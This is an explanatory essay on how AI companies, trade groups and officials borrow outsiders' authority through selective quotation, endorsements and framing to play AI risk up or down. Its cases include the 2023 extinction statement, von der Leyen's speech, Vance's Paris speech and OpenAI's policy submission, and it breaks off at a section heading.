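# How commercial interests shape public framing of AI risk through borrowed authority

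## What is borrowed authority?

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI), or protection against it, often use other people's words when they argue publicly about how dangerous the technology is. Borrowed authority is the use of a trusted outsider's words, name or office to support a message that serves the borrower's commercial interest. The message may be risk-dismissive (AI risks are small, speculative or less urgent than the cost of regulation) or risk-alarmed (AI risks are grave and call for urgent action, spending or special oversight).

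Suppose a health minister tells a conference that AI could spare nurses a lot of paperwork and that she would hate to see rules get in the way of that. She adds that nobody has tested these systems well enough to use them for diagnosis. The next morning, a company that sells diagnostic software issues a press release saying only that the minister "would hate to see rules get in the way". Two trade papers copy the line. Four months later, at a hearing on medical software, a legislator asks the regulator why it wants a testing requirement that the minister herself opposes.

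### From a remark to a hearing

Five steps connect the conference to the hearing: the original statement, selection, a change of context, amplification and the return to policy. The original statement was about paperwork and made an exception for diagnosis. In the selection step, the company kept one clause and dropped both the reference to paperwork and the exception. Walton and Macagno (2009), in *Wrenching from Context*, treat this kind of move as a manipulation of commitments, in which someone uses misquotation or selective quotation to attribute to a speaker a position she never took.

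Inside the Arts' *More Reasons Not To Use Contextomy* (2023) describes an example from book publishing. The critic James Marriott reviewed a book by Jordan Peterson for *The Times* and called the review "probably the most negative thing I have ever written". He did praise one chapter as "one of the most sensitive and lucid passages of prose" by Peterson. The publisher changed his words as well as trimming them, and the cover quote, "the most lucid and touching prose Peterson has ever written", appeared to describe the whole book.

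Even a full quotation can mislead when its context changes. If the minister had spoken only about paperwork, and the company had printed her whole speech beside an advertisement for its diagnostic software, many readers might well have assumed that her approval extended to the software.

Amplification follows when others repeat the line, and public relations people plan for it. PR News' *Third Parties Help Get Your Message To Political Parties* advises readers to hold an event and then release a report that a credible third party has endorsed, so that a month or two later any reporter can find it online as corroborating background. The trouble lies in the word "corroborating". Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosopher's study of how laypeople should choose between rival authorities, works out when a second voice adds evidence to the first. Let H be the claim, X the first speaker and Y the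 second. The weight of X's word depends on a ratio:

P(X asserts H, if H is true) ÷ P(X asserts H, if H is false)

Adding Y multiplies that ratio by another one:

P(Y asserts H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y asserts H, given that X does and H is false)

Suppose a minister would call a system safe 80 per cent of the time if it were safe and 40 per cent of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 40, or 2, so her statement doubles the odds that the system is safe. Now suppose a trade paper prints 90 per cent of the press releases that quote her, whether or not she is right. Its report has a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1, so the combined ratio stays at 2, even if ten such papers print the release. Goldman calls a source like this paper a "non-discriminating reflector". A story by a reporter who had rung the minister's office or had the software tested could add evidence, because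 that reporter might have found a mistake.

The return to policy can happen by accident, as when a legislator reads a trade paper in good faith, or it can be part of someone's job. PR News' *Politics Makes Strange Bedfellows* describes "third party outreach", in which a campaign finds groups outside its own industry that agree with part of its position and asks them to take a supporting message to legislative or agency staff. Whether the message then changes a rule is a question for studies of regulatory capture, the process by which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public.

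### Why the words carry weight

The company's edit changed the framing of the minister's remark. The communication scholar Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable in a text, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. The half-quote changed the problem from untested software to rules, and the natural remedy from testing to having fewer rules.

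Entman illustrated the strength of such effects with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that the safer programme would save 200 people, 72 per cent chose it, but only 22 per cent did when told that 400 would die, which is the same outcome. Entman concluded that what a text leaves out can guide an audience as much as what it includes. He also cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences readers, who bring their own beliefs.

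Readers are also influenced by whose name is on a text. Source credibility is how expert and trustworthy an audience believes a source to be. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave history students at Yale identical articles under different names. An article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer (rated trustworthy by 94 per cent of the class) or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* (1 per cent). Across four topics, a net 23.0 per cent of cases moved towards the article's position under a trusted name, against 6.6 per cent under a distrusted one, although the students learned about the same number of facts either way. The effect varied by topic. For the submarine article, the net change was 36 per cent under Oppenheimer's name and zero under *Pravda*'s, while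 on the future of cinemas a film-gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine. The main analysis covered only 61 students. A month later, they had begun to separate the content from its source, and their scepticism towards the distrusted names had faded.

Public relations practitioners call this idea third-party endorsement, or having someone outside the company carry or confirm its message. Merrill Rose, an executive at the public relations firm Porter/Novelli, described it as "Put your words in someone else's mouth," according to the Detroit weekly Metro Times. According to PR News' *Third-Party Endorsements Help Drive Successful Campaigns*, the endorser must come across as a credible authority and as entirely independent, and the article's list of likely endorsers starts with government agencies that have oversight authority. In its best example, from the early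 1990s, a couple in Indianapolis claimed to have found a foreign object in a can of Pepsi. David Shank, who helped with the company's publicity, kept pointing reporters to the local spokesman of the Food and Drug Administration, who had expressed complete confidence in the bottling process. Shank recalled that the agency's spokespeople wore a quasi-military uniform at the time, and that this helped. By Shank's account, the agency did hold the view that Pepsi passed on, so borrowing authority doesn't have to involve distortion.

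Practitioners may overrate the technique. Howes (2010), in *Implied Third-Party Endorsement and Source Credibility in Public Relations*, cites Kirk Hallahan's review of 11 studies comparing news coverage with advertising, which gave only mild support to the idea that appearing as news makes a message more persuasive. In her own experiment with 514 people, the main difference between channels was that readers found a press release on the company's own website less credible than the rest. These studies concern the endorsement that news coverage implies, not quotations from named officials. Still, Howes's result suggests that a company may gain less from an independent outlet's prestige than from publishing its message somewhere other than its own website.

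### When deferring to experts is reasonable

Hardly anyone can check a technical claim about an AI model alone, and leaning on people who can is ordinary good sense. The philosopher Douglas Walton spent much of his career on the form of argument involved. In the version that Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, sets out, a source E is an expert in the subject to which a proposition A belongs; E asserts that A is true; therefore A is true. Walton calls the argument defeasible, meaning that it is reasonable to accept the conclusion for now and that new information can overturn it. Six questions test it:

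- How credible is E as an expert source?
- Is E an expert in the field that A belongs to?
- What did E assert that implies A?
- Is E personally reliable?
- Is A consistent with what other experts assert?
- Does E's assertion rest on evidence?

If someone raises one of these questions and nobody can answer it adequately, the argument lapses, while each good answer strengthens it. The press release about the minister fails the third question, since nothing she said implies that diagnostic software can go without testing. It is also weak on the second, because a minister's authority comes from her office, and Walton carefully distinguishes authority in general from expertise.

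Walton advises accepting an expert's word tentatively unless there is reason not to, while staying ready to question it. Questioning it can be hard because of what he describes as a halo effect around expert pronouncements, which a clever speaker can exploit to make anyone who asks a question look presumptuous. He also discusses the philosopher Mizrahi's harsher view that experts do only slightly better than chance, and that their say-so therefore gives weak support or none. Walton replies that Mizrahi reduces the argument to "an expert says so" and leaves out the further premises that make some appeals to experts much better than others.

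Experts also disagree, and a layperson then has to choose whom to believe. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past track records, which he thinks may be the best of the five. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that novices can settle a real dispute this way. For example, a novice would need to know a good deal of the science to judge whether scientists who agree reached their view independently. Levy argues that people mostly use the five criteria to extend their existing trust to new sources, so the criteria help those who already trusted reliable sources.

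In a dispute between two AI researchers over how a model will behave, Levy's objection has real force, and an outsider will struggle.

Borrowed authority is often easier to test, because the useful checks need no technical knowledge. Anyone can look up what the minister said, what she was talking about and who paid for the report. Deferring to an expert is well justified when she is named and speaking within her own field, the quotation keeps her meaning, and colleagues who did their own work broadly agree.

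### Independent experts, paid experts and executives

When a company quotes an independent expert, it does not control what she thinks, so readers mainly need to check the quotation. If the company pays her, the opinion itself also comes into question. Goldman gives the example of a witness whom defendants regularly hire and whose future income depends on testifying strongly today. He also cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of reports sponsored by non-profits and 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. This difference does not by itself prove distortion, since companies may choose to sponsor trials of the drugs that look most promising.

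An executive who appears as an expert is an industry insider who borrows authority from the host, such as a Senate committee or a news outlet. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* describes how this happened in Washington. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator John Kennedy invited Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, to "tell us what rules to implement". News coverage introduced Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, as an expert first, although his company was selling to the US military. Such people may know the technology extremely well, but the label "expert" leaves out their commercial interest, which the audience needs to know about.

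### Who sells what

The products suggest which message each business would favour. These are expectations drawn from the business models, and a given company may defy them.

| Seller | Product | Message one would expect | Pull in the other direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta | AI models | Risk-dismissive, where rules would delay or restrict a product | Warnings advertise a model's power, and costly rules may hurt smaller rivals more |
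| Chip and cloud companies, such as Nvidia and Amazon Web Services | Computing power | Risk-dismissive about limits on computing | Alarm about foreign rivals can bring public money for infrastructure |
| Investors | Capital, for a share of the growth | Risk-dismissive about the companies they own | Risk-alarmed if they also own security or testing firms |
| Security companies | Defences against AI-enabled attacks | Risk-alarmed | Many buyers want reassurance that AI is safe to adopt |
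| Auditors and testers | Assessments and certificates | Risk-alarmed enough to make testing compulsory | Paying clients want good marks |
| Insurers | Cover against losses | Risk-alarmed when selling cover | The risk must look small enough to insure |

One company can appear in several rows. Microsoft rents out computing power and partners with OpenAI, and Google builds models and sells cloud services.

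The last three rows contain the safety vendors, companies that sell defence, testing, auditing, detection or insurance against AI risks. Non-profit evaluators and campaigners may issue the same warnings, but they have no product whose sales rise with alarm. Their claims still need checking, because they have funders to satisfy and careers to build, and Goldman notes that a research community may exaggerate the strength of its evidence to improve its funding prospects. Calling them vendors would misdescribe that incentive, though a non-profit that charges for its tests is closer to being one.

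### Interest, sincerity and truth

A claim raises three separate questions: who gains from it, whether the speaker believes it, and whether it is true. A security salesman may sincerely believe a false warning, or repeat a true one without believing it. Goldman points out that interests can bias even sincere opinions, so a claim still needs checking when there is evidence that the speaker believes it.

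Walton uses a distinction from the philosopher John Pollock. An observer who sees an object that looks red, and then learns that a red light is shining on it, loses a reason to think the object is red but gains no reason to think it is some other colour. Similarly, a commercial interest in a claim weakens the inference from "she says so" to "it is so" without showing that the claim is false or insincere. The interest is a reason to check the claim, and where two experts conflict and nothing else separates them, Goldman holds that a layperson may justifiably put more trust in the one without the bias.

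## How is borrowed authority identified in a text?

A reader could catch the company that trimmed the health minister's remark just by comparing the quotation with the speech. Real cases are often harder because every quotation may be accurate. The writer then borrows authority through smaller choices, such as the title given to a speaker or a verb with no subject. Critical discourse analysis, the close study of how a text's wording builds authority and assigns responsibility, is a common method for finding these choices.

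*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) sets out a widely used three-stage method from the linguist Norman Fairclough. In the description stage, the analyst studies vocabulary and grammar to see how the writer pictures the world, what the writer approves of, and what relationship the writer assumes with the reader. In the interpretation stage, the analyst also considers who produced the text, for whom, and which earlier texts it draws on. In the explanation stage, the analyst asks why people in this position write this way and how their writing might affect who holds power. Fairclough expected analysts to move back and forth between the stages.

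Suppose a company's website says, "Leading scientists agree that AI must be deployed responsibly." An analyst would first mark whom the company quotes and what title it gives them. Here it quotes nobody in particular, and readers can't check the title "leading scientists" without names. She would also mark the absence of any scientist who disagrees. Finally, she would look for who is responsible. "Must be deployed" has no agent, so the sentence doesn't assign the duty to anyone, including the company that deploys the AI. In the interpretation stage, she would try to find the scientists, who may have signed a letter about something else. To explain why the company cited them, she would need evidence from outside the text.

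### The extinction statement of May 2023

Scientists and the heads of leading AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and then places this task beside "other societal-scale risks", with pandemics and nuclear war as the examples.

The statement's grammatical subject is "mitigating", a verb form that needs no doer, so responsibility for it could fall to governments, companies or the signatories themselves. "Global priority" ranks the task without specifying what it involves, so someone who wants a ban and someone who wants a research grant can both sign. The statement attributes the danger to "AI" rather than to the firms that build it. The wording also presupposes that a risk of extinction exists ("the") and that it belongs in the same class as pandemics and nuclear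 war ("other").

These omissions have an innocent explanation. The center wrote in its preamble that severe risks were hard to raise and that a succinct statement should help open up discussion. A sentence naming a law or a culprit would probably have attracted fewer signatures.

The preamble's second stated purpose was to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took the risks seriously. The list of names was therefore as much a part of the message as the sentence itself. The center sorted the signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, are in the first group, while Sam Altman of OpenAI is in the second. Of the first 50 people on the list, 20 had positions at companies that build AI models, and the center put 13 of those 20 under "AI Scientists". The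 label is fair for people who spent years in research, but it draws attention away from their employers, although the list does give each person's job.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) is the most useful document for the interpretation stage. Its headline begins "Top AI Scientists Warn", and its first sentence names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, before Altman and Hassabis. The headline also strengthens the signatories' claim. They had asked for the risk of extinction from AI to be given priority alongside nuclear war, but the headline puts the risk itself "on Scale with Nuclear War". A person can think that a small chance of extinction deserves the same priority as nuclear war without thinking the two dangers are equally large.

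The German broadcaster DW's headline, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, attributes the warning to executives, while the other headline attributes it to scientists. Both are accurate, since both kinds of people signed. But "executives" gives readers a much stronger reason to think of a commercial interest than "scientists" does.

The Australian broadcaster ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* credits the non-profit with persuading major industry players to speak out, so it would be a mistake to assume that the companies organised all this. The center gained prestige from both the professors and the executives who signed, and the executives benefited from appearing alongside professors. Whether the alarm also helped the executives commercially is a separate question. The single-sentence statement does not mention present harms, but the center's press release called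 it "crucial" to address the negative effects that people were already feeling. It also noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

### Von der Leyen's speech of September 2023

Three and a half months later, Ursula von der Leyen (2023), in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, read the whole sentence to the European Parliament. She was president of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, so the warning now had a high public office behind it. Her passage on AI goes through six topics, and coding each for the people she credits and the people she wants to act gives this result:

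| Topic, in order | Whom she credits | Who is to act |
|---|---|---|
| Gains in healthcare, productivity and climate policy | Nobody | AI, as the subject of the verbs |
| The extinction sentence | "Hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" | Nobody |
| The AI Act, a binding EU law then under negotiation | The Parliament and the Council of member governments | The EU's lawmakers, by adopting it quickly |
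| A global panel modelled on the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC | The IPCC, as the model | "scientists, tech companies and independent experts" |
| Access to European supercomputers | Past European investment | The EU, for the benefit of AI start-ups |
| Voluntary rules in the United States | "seven major tech companies" | AI companies in Europe, by following the AI Act's principles early |

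In the second row, von der Leyen names no signatory, company or organiser. The word "developers" is the only hint that some of the people giving the warning make the product. In the fourth row, she lists tech companies separately from "independent experts", which suggests that she saw the difference.

Coding the last row requires another document, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which identifies the seven companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Senior people from at least five of them (Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed the extinction statement. The coding's most telling result is that much the same group appears twice in the speech, first as witnesses to a danger and then as an example of good conduct, under descriptions that don't reveal the overlap.

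The comparison also shows a change in wording. The White House announced "commitments", such as testing models before release, protecting them from theft and developing watermarks for AI-generated content. Von der Leyen called them "rules", a word that usually implies enforcement.

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI companies talk about future catastrophe to make present harms seem smaller and to present themselves as the only people able to control their creations. He relies heavily on a speech in which, by his account, von der Leyen repeated the words of a letter by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and, "a few seconds later", praised the voluntary rules. The primary texts don't quite support this. A non-profit published the letter, and the two chief executives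 were among many signatories. About 370 words separate the sentence on extinction from the voluntary rules, which at an ordinary speaking pace is closer to three minutes than a few seconds. Much of the passage in between is about the AI Act, and von der Leyen called for its adoption "as soon as possible".

Von der Leyen's praise was also brief. She said that Europe needed an open dialogue with AI developers and offered the American arrangement as an example. She then asked companies to adopt the AI Act's principles voluntarily before it came into force, presenting this as a step toward the law. She took a similar position at the British government's AI summit that November, where she described a European AI Office that would enforce common rules for the most advanced models in all 27 member states (von der Leyen, 2023, *Remarks of President von der Leyen at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit*).

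Other readers quickly inferred a motive. An Italian mailing-list post, *La Presidente von der Leyen e il "rischio di estinzione da IA"*, called the speech a textbook case of regulatory capture. That may be right, but the coding fits at least two other explanations equally well. Von der Leyen may have used a frightening quotation to speed up a law she already wanted, or a speechwriter may have just picked a famous sentence. Drafts, meeting records or interviews with her staff could help distinguish between these explanations. The signatories' motives are just as hard to determine, because a sincere scientist and a calculating executive signed the same statement.

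The two texts are also not a complete case of borrowed authority, because neither contains a company quoting von der Leyen to sell a product or to argue against a rule. They show how her office became attached to a warning that companies could later quote. The Italian news agency ANSA (2023) reported that the warning was about an "urgent need", although the word "urgent" is not in the warning's 22 words.

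The coding also does not settle whether AI could cause extinction, because a text can use "the risk" to take a danger for granted whether or not the danger is real. *Talking existential risk into being* (Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen, 2024) examines the extinction argument itself, using three tests from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He held that speakers implicitly claim that what they say is true, that they mean it and that they are right to say it. The first two claims are close to the questions of truth and sincerity, each of which needs its own evidence.

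### What companies write about safety

One sentence and one speech are too little evidence for conclusions about an industry. De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in *What is Safety?*. They searched each site for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability". Two of the researchers developed a list of codes by marking samples separately, comparing the results and revising the list. One of them then coded the whole collection.

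De and colleagues' central finding is that the companies share out responsibility widely but are vague about accountability. In these documents, responsibility means a duty to prevent future harm, which the companies assign to themselves, users, governments and civil society. Accountability means having to explain and justify harm that a model has actually caused. Google, for example, promised to help shape "responsible governance, accountability, and regulation" without making clear who would face consequences when something went wrong. De and colleagues conclude that a company can look diligent this way while leaving open who would answer for harm. But contracts and courts usually decide who pays for damage, so a web page about safety may never have been the place to look for accountability.

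The study comes closest to borrowed authority where the companies name outsiders. When OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee, it listed former national security officials whom the committee would consult, including the retired US Army general Paul Nakasone. Anthropic announced that Richard Fontaine, the head of a Washington think tank, had joined the trust that advises its leadership, and quoted a trustee as saying, "I am pleased to lend my expertise to this important work". De and colleagues treat such passages as performances of legitimacy. However, a company would publish much the same announcement whether its committee was excellent or decorative, so readers can't judge the committee from the text alone.

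A company can also borrow authority from a whole industry. Anthropic compared its model evaluations to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and to flight tests for new aircraft. Public regulators can shut down a nuclear plant or ground a plane, and the comparison extends some of the reassurance from that oversight to a company that wrote its own safety policy.

Some texts in the collection served the companies' interests less clearly. Google wrote that leaving certain contentious uses of AI to companies alone would be "undemocratic". Anthropic urged governments to act promptly but asked them to keep regulation "as surgical as possible".

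### What executives write about technology

Pérez-Urbina studied individuals rather than companies and quantified his results. He examined what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive and often uncritical trust in technology as the best answer to complex social problems. He listed 19 people with power over how AI is funded and built, found 32 eligible texts, and kept 14, two each by Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla, Sundar Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman and Hemant Taneja. The texts date from 2017 to 2025.

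He then coded them sentence by sentence. One set of codes covers the doctrine itself, such as the promise of a utopian future, and another covers responses to concerns, from dismissal to a proposed remedy. Each code has a weight of 1 or 2, and he adjusts the counts to a rate per 1,000 words. The weighted totals for and against the doctrine, here called PRO and ANTI, give two scores:

Adherence = PRO − ANTI

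Balance = the smaller of PRO and ANTI ÷ (PRO + ANTI)

His example is a 2,000-word text in which six sentences present technology as the driver of progress (weight 2) and four overrate efficiency (weight 1). That is three and two sentences per 1,000 words, so the text scores 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points. If its responses to concerns add 2 more, its PRO total is 10. With an ANTI total of 5, adherence is 5 and balance is 5 ÷ 15, or about 0.33. Balance runs from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for an even one.

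In 13 of the 14 texts, the writer admitted a risk and then managed, justified or resolved it in a way that favoured technology. The exception, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, admits no concerns. Pérez-Urbina's example is a book in which the investor Hemant Taneja and his co-author Kevin Maney warn that today's technologies have "too much destructive potential" while arguing for investment in more responsible technology companies. Pérez-Urbina calls the combination of an admitted risk and a technological remedy "particularly insidious", because the admission validates the reader's concern and the turn to technology then seems natural.

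The pattern is real, but it is only a rough guide to sincerity. Amodei's remarks on Anthropic's safety policy at the 2023 summit are among the 13, yet Pérez-Urbina scores them as the text most strongly opposed to the doctrine. A technical remedy earns 2 points for PRO whether or not it is good, so an engineer who proposes a software patch for a software fault gets a higher PRO score. Under the same scheme, von der Leyen's call for the AI Act would count on the other side because the remedy does not rest mainly on technology.

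The executives also differed widely. Five of the seven moved towards the doctrine over time. Pichai's 2020 article in favour of regulation leaned slightly against the doctrine, while his 2025 article on a "golden age of innovation" was strongly for it. Pérez-Urbina warns that such shifts may reflect the audience or the occasion rather than a change of conviction.

All 14 texts are by people speaking for themselves, so they show more about the message than about how authority is borrowed. *Rizika umělé inteligence v diskurzu technologických firem* (2026), a master's thesis in sociology from Charles University, studies something closer to borrowing, how companies take over critics' language. It analysed 143 news texts from the websites of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and examined whether the companies push criticism of AI aside or co-opt it by adopting it as their own. It found that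 pushing some criticism aside helps them co-opt the rest. Companies take up the critical vocabulary of risk but drop the parts that could threaten their position or the further development of AI under present arrangements. For example, a company might publish a long account of how it measures bias in a hiring tool but never address the critics' question of whether anyone should sell such a tool.

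### Objections to the method

Critics of discourse analysis have long complained that analysts find what their politics lead them to expect. The researchers cited here are open about their views. De and colleagues want to warn fellow researchers against legitimising corporate framings, and Pérez-Urbina calls his paper "an anti-TSD piece of discourse from a concerned techno-optimist", using his abbreviation for the doctrine.

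The main safeguard in these studies is openness. De and colleagues published their codebook and documents and used two coders to develop the codes, but did not report how often the two agreed. Pérez-Urbina published his selection rules, codes and weights, and coded every text in full so that he could not pick only the convenient passages. His scores make his judgements easier to compare, but they still depend on the codes he assigned and the weights he chose. The Charles University thesis uses what sociologists call sensitising concepts, loose guides to what might matter, and moves back and forth between theory and texts. This approach can turn up unexpected findings, but the analyst's preferences may also influence the results.

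Another criticism is that the samples are small, most obviously Pérez-Urbina's 14 texts. His selection rules favour people who write long essays, and they exclude Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who had published nothing eligible. De and colleagues accept that their readings do not generalise. The thesis covers nearly twice as many documents as they do and adds Meta, so the pattern is harder to attribute to one company's house style.

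Computers can cover far more text than human readers can. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) combined word counts with reading by hand to study 454 OpenAI documents from 2015 to 2025. "Ethics" and related words appeared in only 16 of the 424 web articles, while in 2024 alone "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times and "risk" 386 times. Word counts are hard to dismiss as politically biased, but they don't show whether a word is part of a moral argument, so reading was also needed. The article that mentioned ethics most often announced a new chief compliance officer, whose job title at Uber had included the word.

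The most serious gap is that none of these studies, including the thesis, measured how the texts affect readers. Pérez-Urbina says he will avoid claims about effects, but he argues that repetition makes technical fixes seem like common sense. De and colleagues write that corporate communication shapes public expectations. Their design could not show this, and they recommend surveys and experiments.

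Interviews can narrow the gap a little. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) combined a computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They asked how the professionals understood the topics the analysis had identified, and found that people use frames to cope with practical difficulties, such as deciding who is responsible for AI's effects on society. But AI professionals aren't typical readers, and an interview can't establish whether someone would have thought differently if the same words had come from a less trusted speaker.

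## How do AI companies play risk down?

AI companies rarely deny that their products carry risk. More often they acknowledge some risk but argue that rules would do more harm, saying that regulation stifles innovation, that China will win, that the dangers are speculative, or that nobody knows enough yet to write good laws. A company can make these arguments itself, but they may be more persuasive coming from a trusted outsider. Politicians can speak about national priorities, and scientists about what machines can do. To make the argument about China, one industry group turned to people who post videos about family life.

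### "Regulation stifles innovation"

US Vice President JD Vance gave companies an official version of this argument at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, that the future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", and that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". Two other passages in Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), suit the industry less well. Vance advised governments to be suspicious when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, since the rules may serve the incumbent, and he said near the end that his argument didn't mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window".

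About three weeks later, Richards (2025), a policy director at the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published an article praising the speech. He quoted the line about killing an industry accurately but left out both awkward passages. He also changed a sentence about workers. Vance had promised to "fight for policies that ensure" that AI makes workers more productive, and had said "we expect that they will reap the rewards". Richards omitted the promise to fight for policies and rendered the second part as "we expect to reap the rewards", which no longer identifies workers as the people who gain. This may be a careless transcription, but readers have no reason to suspect an error in a passage marked as a quotation.

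In Paris, Vance had complained about foreign governments, particularly the European Union. Richards applied the complaint to Colorado, Texas, California and Virginia, where legislators were considering what he called "EU-style AI regulation", and concluded that Congress should set a single national strategy. Vance may well agree, but his speech did not mention state laws.

OpenAI used the speech ten days after Richards did. The White House was collecting proposals for a national AI plan, and Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, began the company's submission with a quotation from President Trump. His first sentence credited Vance with saying that AI will "make people more productive, more prosperous, and more free". (Vance said "us" rather than "people".) An OpenAI opinion piece on the Fox News website used the same quotation. Lehane also asked for relief from the "781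 and counting" AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. Under his proposal, companies that joined a voluntary partnership with the federal government would gain protection from liability and from state rules on the safety of the most advanced models.

The health minister's words in the earlier example were useful because other people trusted her. Lehane, by contrast, quoted the president and vice-president to their own staff, who already knew what the two men thought. By quoting them, he presented OpenAI's request as a way to carry out the administration's policy, which perhaps made it harder for an official to refuse, but he added no evidence that state laws do harm. Vance's question about incumbents applies here too, because OpenAI was one of the largest companies in its market and an incumbent can benefit from asking for fewer rules as well as for more.

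Other favourable accounts of the speech differed in what they included. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, highlighted his line about not having come to discuss safety. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) was just as favourable but quoted his reservation about safety, so writers who left it out chose to do so.

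Trade groups often speak for start-ups, which attract more sympathy than large companies. NetChoice, a technology trade group, told senators that a pause on state AI laws would spare start-ups from "navigating 50 different regulatory frameworks". Another trade group, Chamber of Progress, warned legislators against driving innovation out of their states. Bloomberg's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) quoted the warning and reported that the group's members include Google, Apple, Amazon and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

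The cost of complying with AI laws is a real policy question, whoever raises it. Suppose that complying with one state's law costs any company $2 million a year. That is a tenth of the budget of a start-up that spends $20 million a year, but only 0.002 per cent of the budget of a company that spends $100 billion. Conflicting requirements across several states could make the start-up's position much worse.

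A count of bills exaggerates the burden of regulation because most bills never become law. TechNet, a network of technology executives, said states had introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in 2025. By that August, five states had passed significant AI-related laws, according to Bloomberg. Legislators can also exempt small companies from the laws they pass.

The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, an essay answering two critics of state regulation, calls the costs of regulation trivial for trillion-dollar companies. That is probably right, but it doesn't help start-ups. The essay's better objection is that the critics compare a patchwork of state laws with a coherent federal law that doesn't exist. If Congress blocked the state laws without passing its own, companies would face almost no lasting AI law.

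### An official who was also an investor

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, served as the White House's "AI and crypto czar" until March 2026. In October 2025, he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) introduced him as the "White House AI czar", while Gizmodo introduced him as a venture capitalist who had made much of his fortune investing in technology companies. As with the headlines about the extinction statement, both labels are accurate, but the White House title makes the accusation sound like a government finding. Neither label shows whether he was right about Anthropic.

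Sacks also used the argument about China. In January 2026, he said that pessimism could make the United States "lose the AI race". The headline of the article that reported this, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (Bove, 2026), again gave his White House title. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that when he left that post, he became co-chair of a presidential science council whose members include Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In August 2026, Fortune reported his complaint that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers.

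Companies and campaigners could use Sacks's position without quoting him. When investors and an OpenAI executive launched a political fund in August 2025, Fortune (2025) described it as aligned with his stance on regulation. His opponents borrowed authority from the same administration. Another Fortune (2025) article noted that Amodei answered the accusation against Anthropic by quoting Vance against Sacks.

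### "China will win"

The argument is that American rules slow American companies down, that the delay lets Chinese companies take the lead, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than whatever the rules would have prevented. In his submission, Lehane supported the first claim by writing that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so China benefits from what he called "regulatory arbitrage". He also used the rivalry to argue that AI companies should be free to train models on copyrighted material.

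The New York essay replies that China regulates AI nationally far more than the United States does and has been catching up anyway. This is a good reason to doubt that regulation decides the race, but it doesn't show that any particular American rule would be harmless, because some rules can be much more burdensome than others.

The argument depends on its third step, which gets less attention. Someone has to estimate the risks that rules would reduce before comparing them with a Chinese lead. Lehane's own description makes it hard to treat those risks as small. He wrote that American companies were approaching artificial general intelligence, and that the Chinese government could compel the developer DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm. If the technology could be that dangerous in a rival's hands, it also needs some care in the United States. Lehane partly accepted this, since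 he proposed that companies and the government work together voluntarily on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

Concern about China also predates any advertising campaign, and many people without shares in AI companies hold it. But one industry group paid to spread it, and many viewers could not tell who was paying.

### Leading the Future

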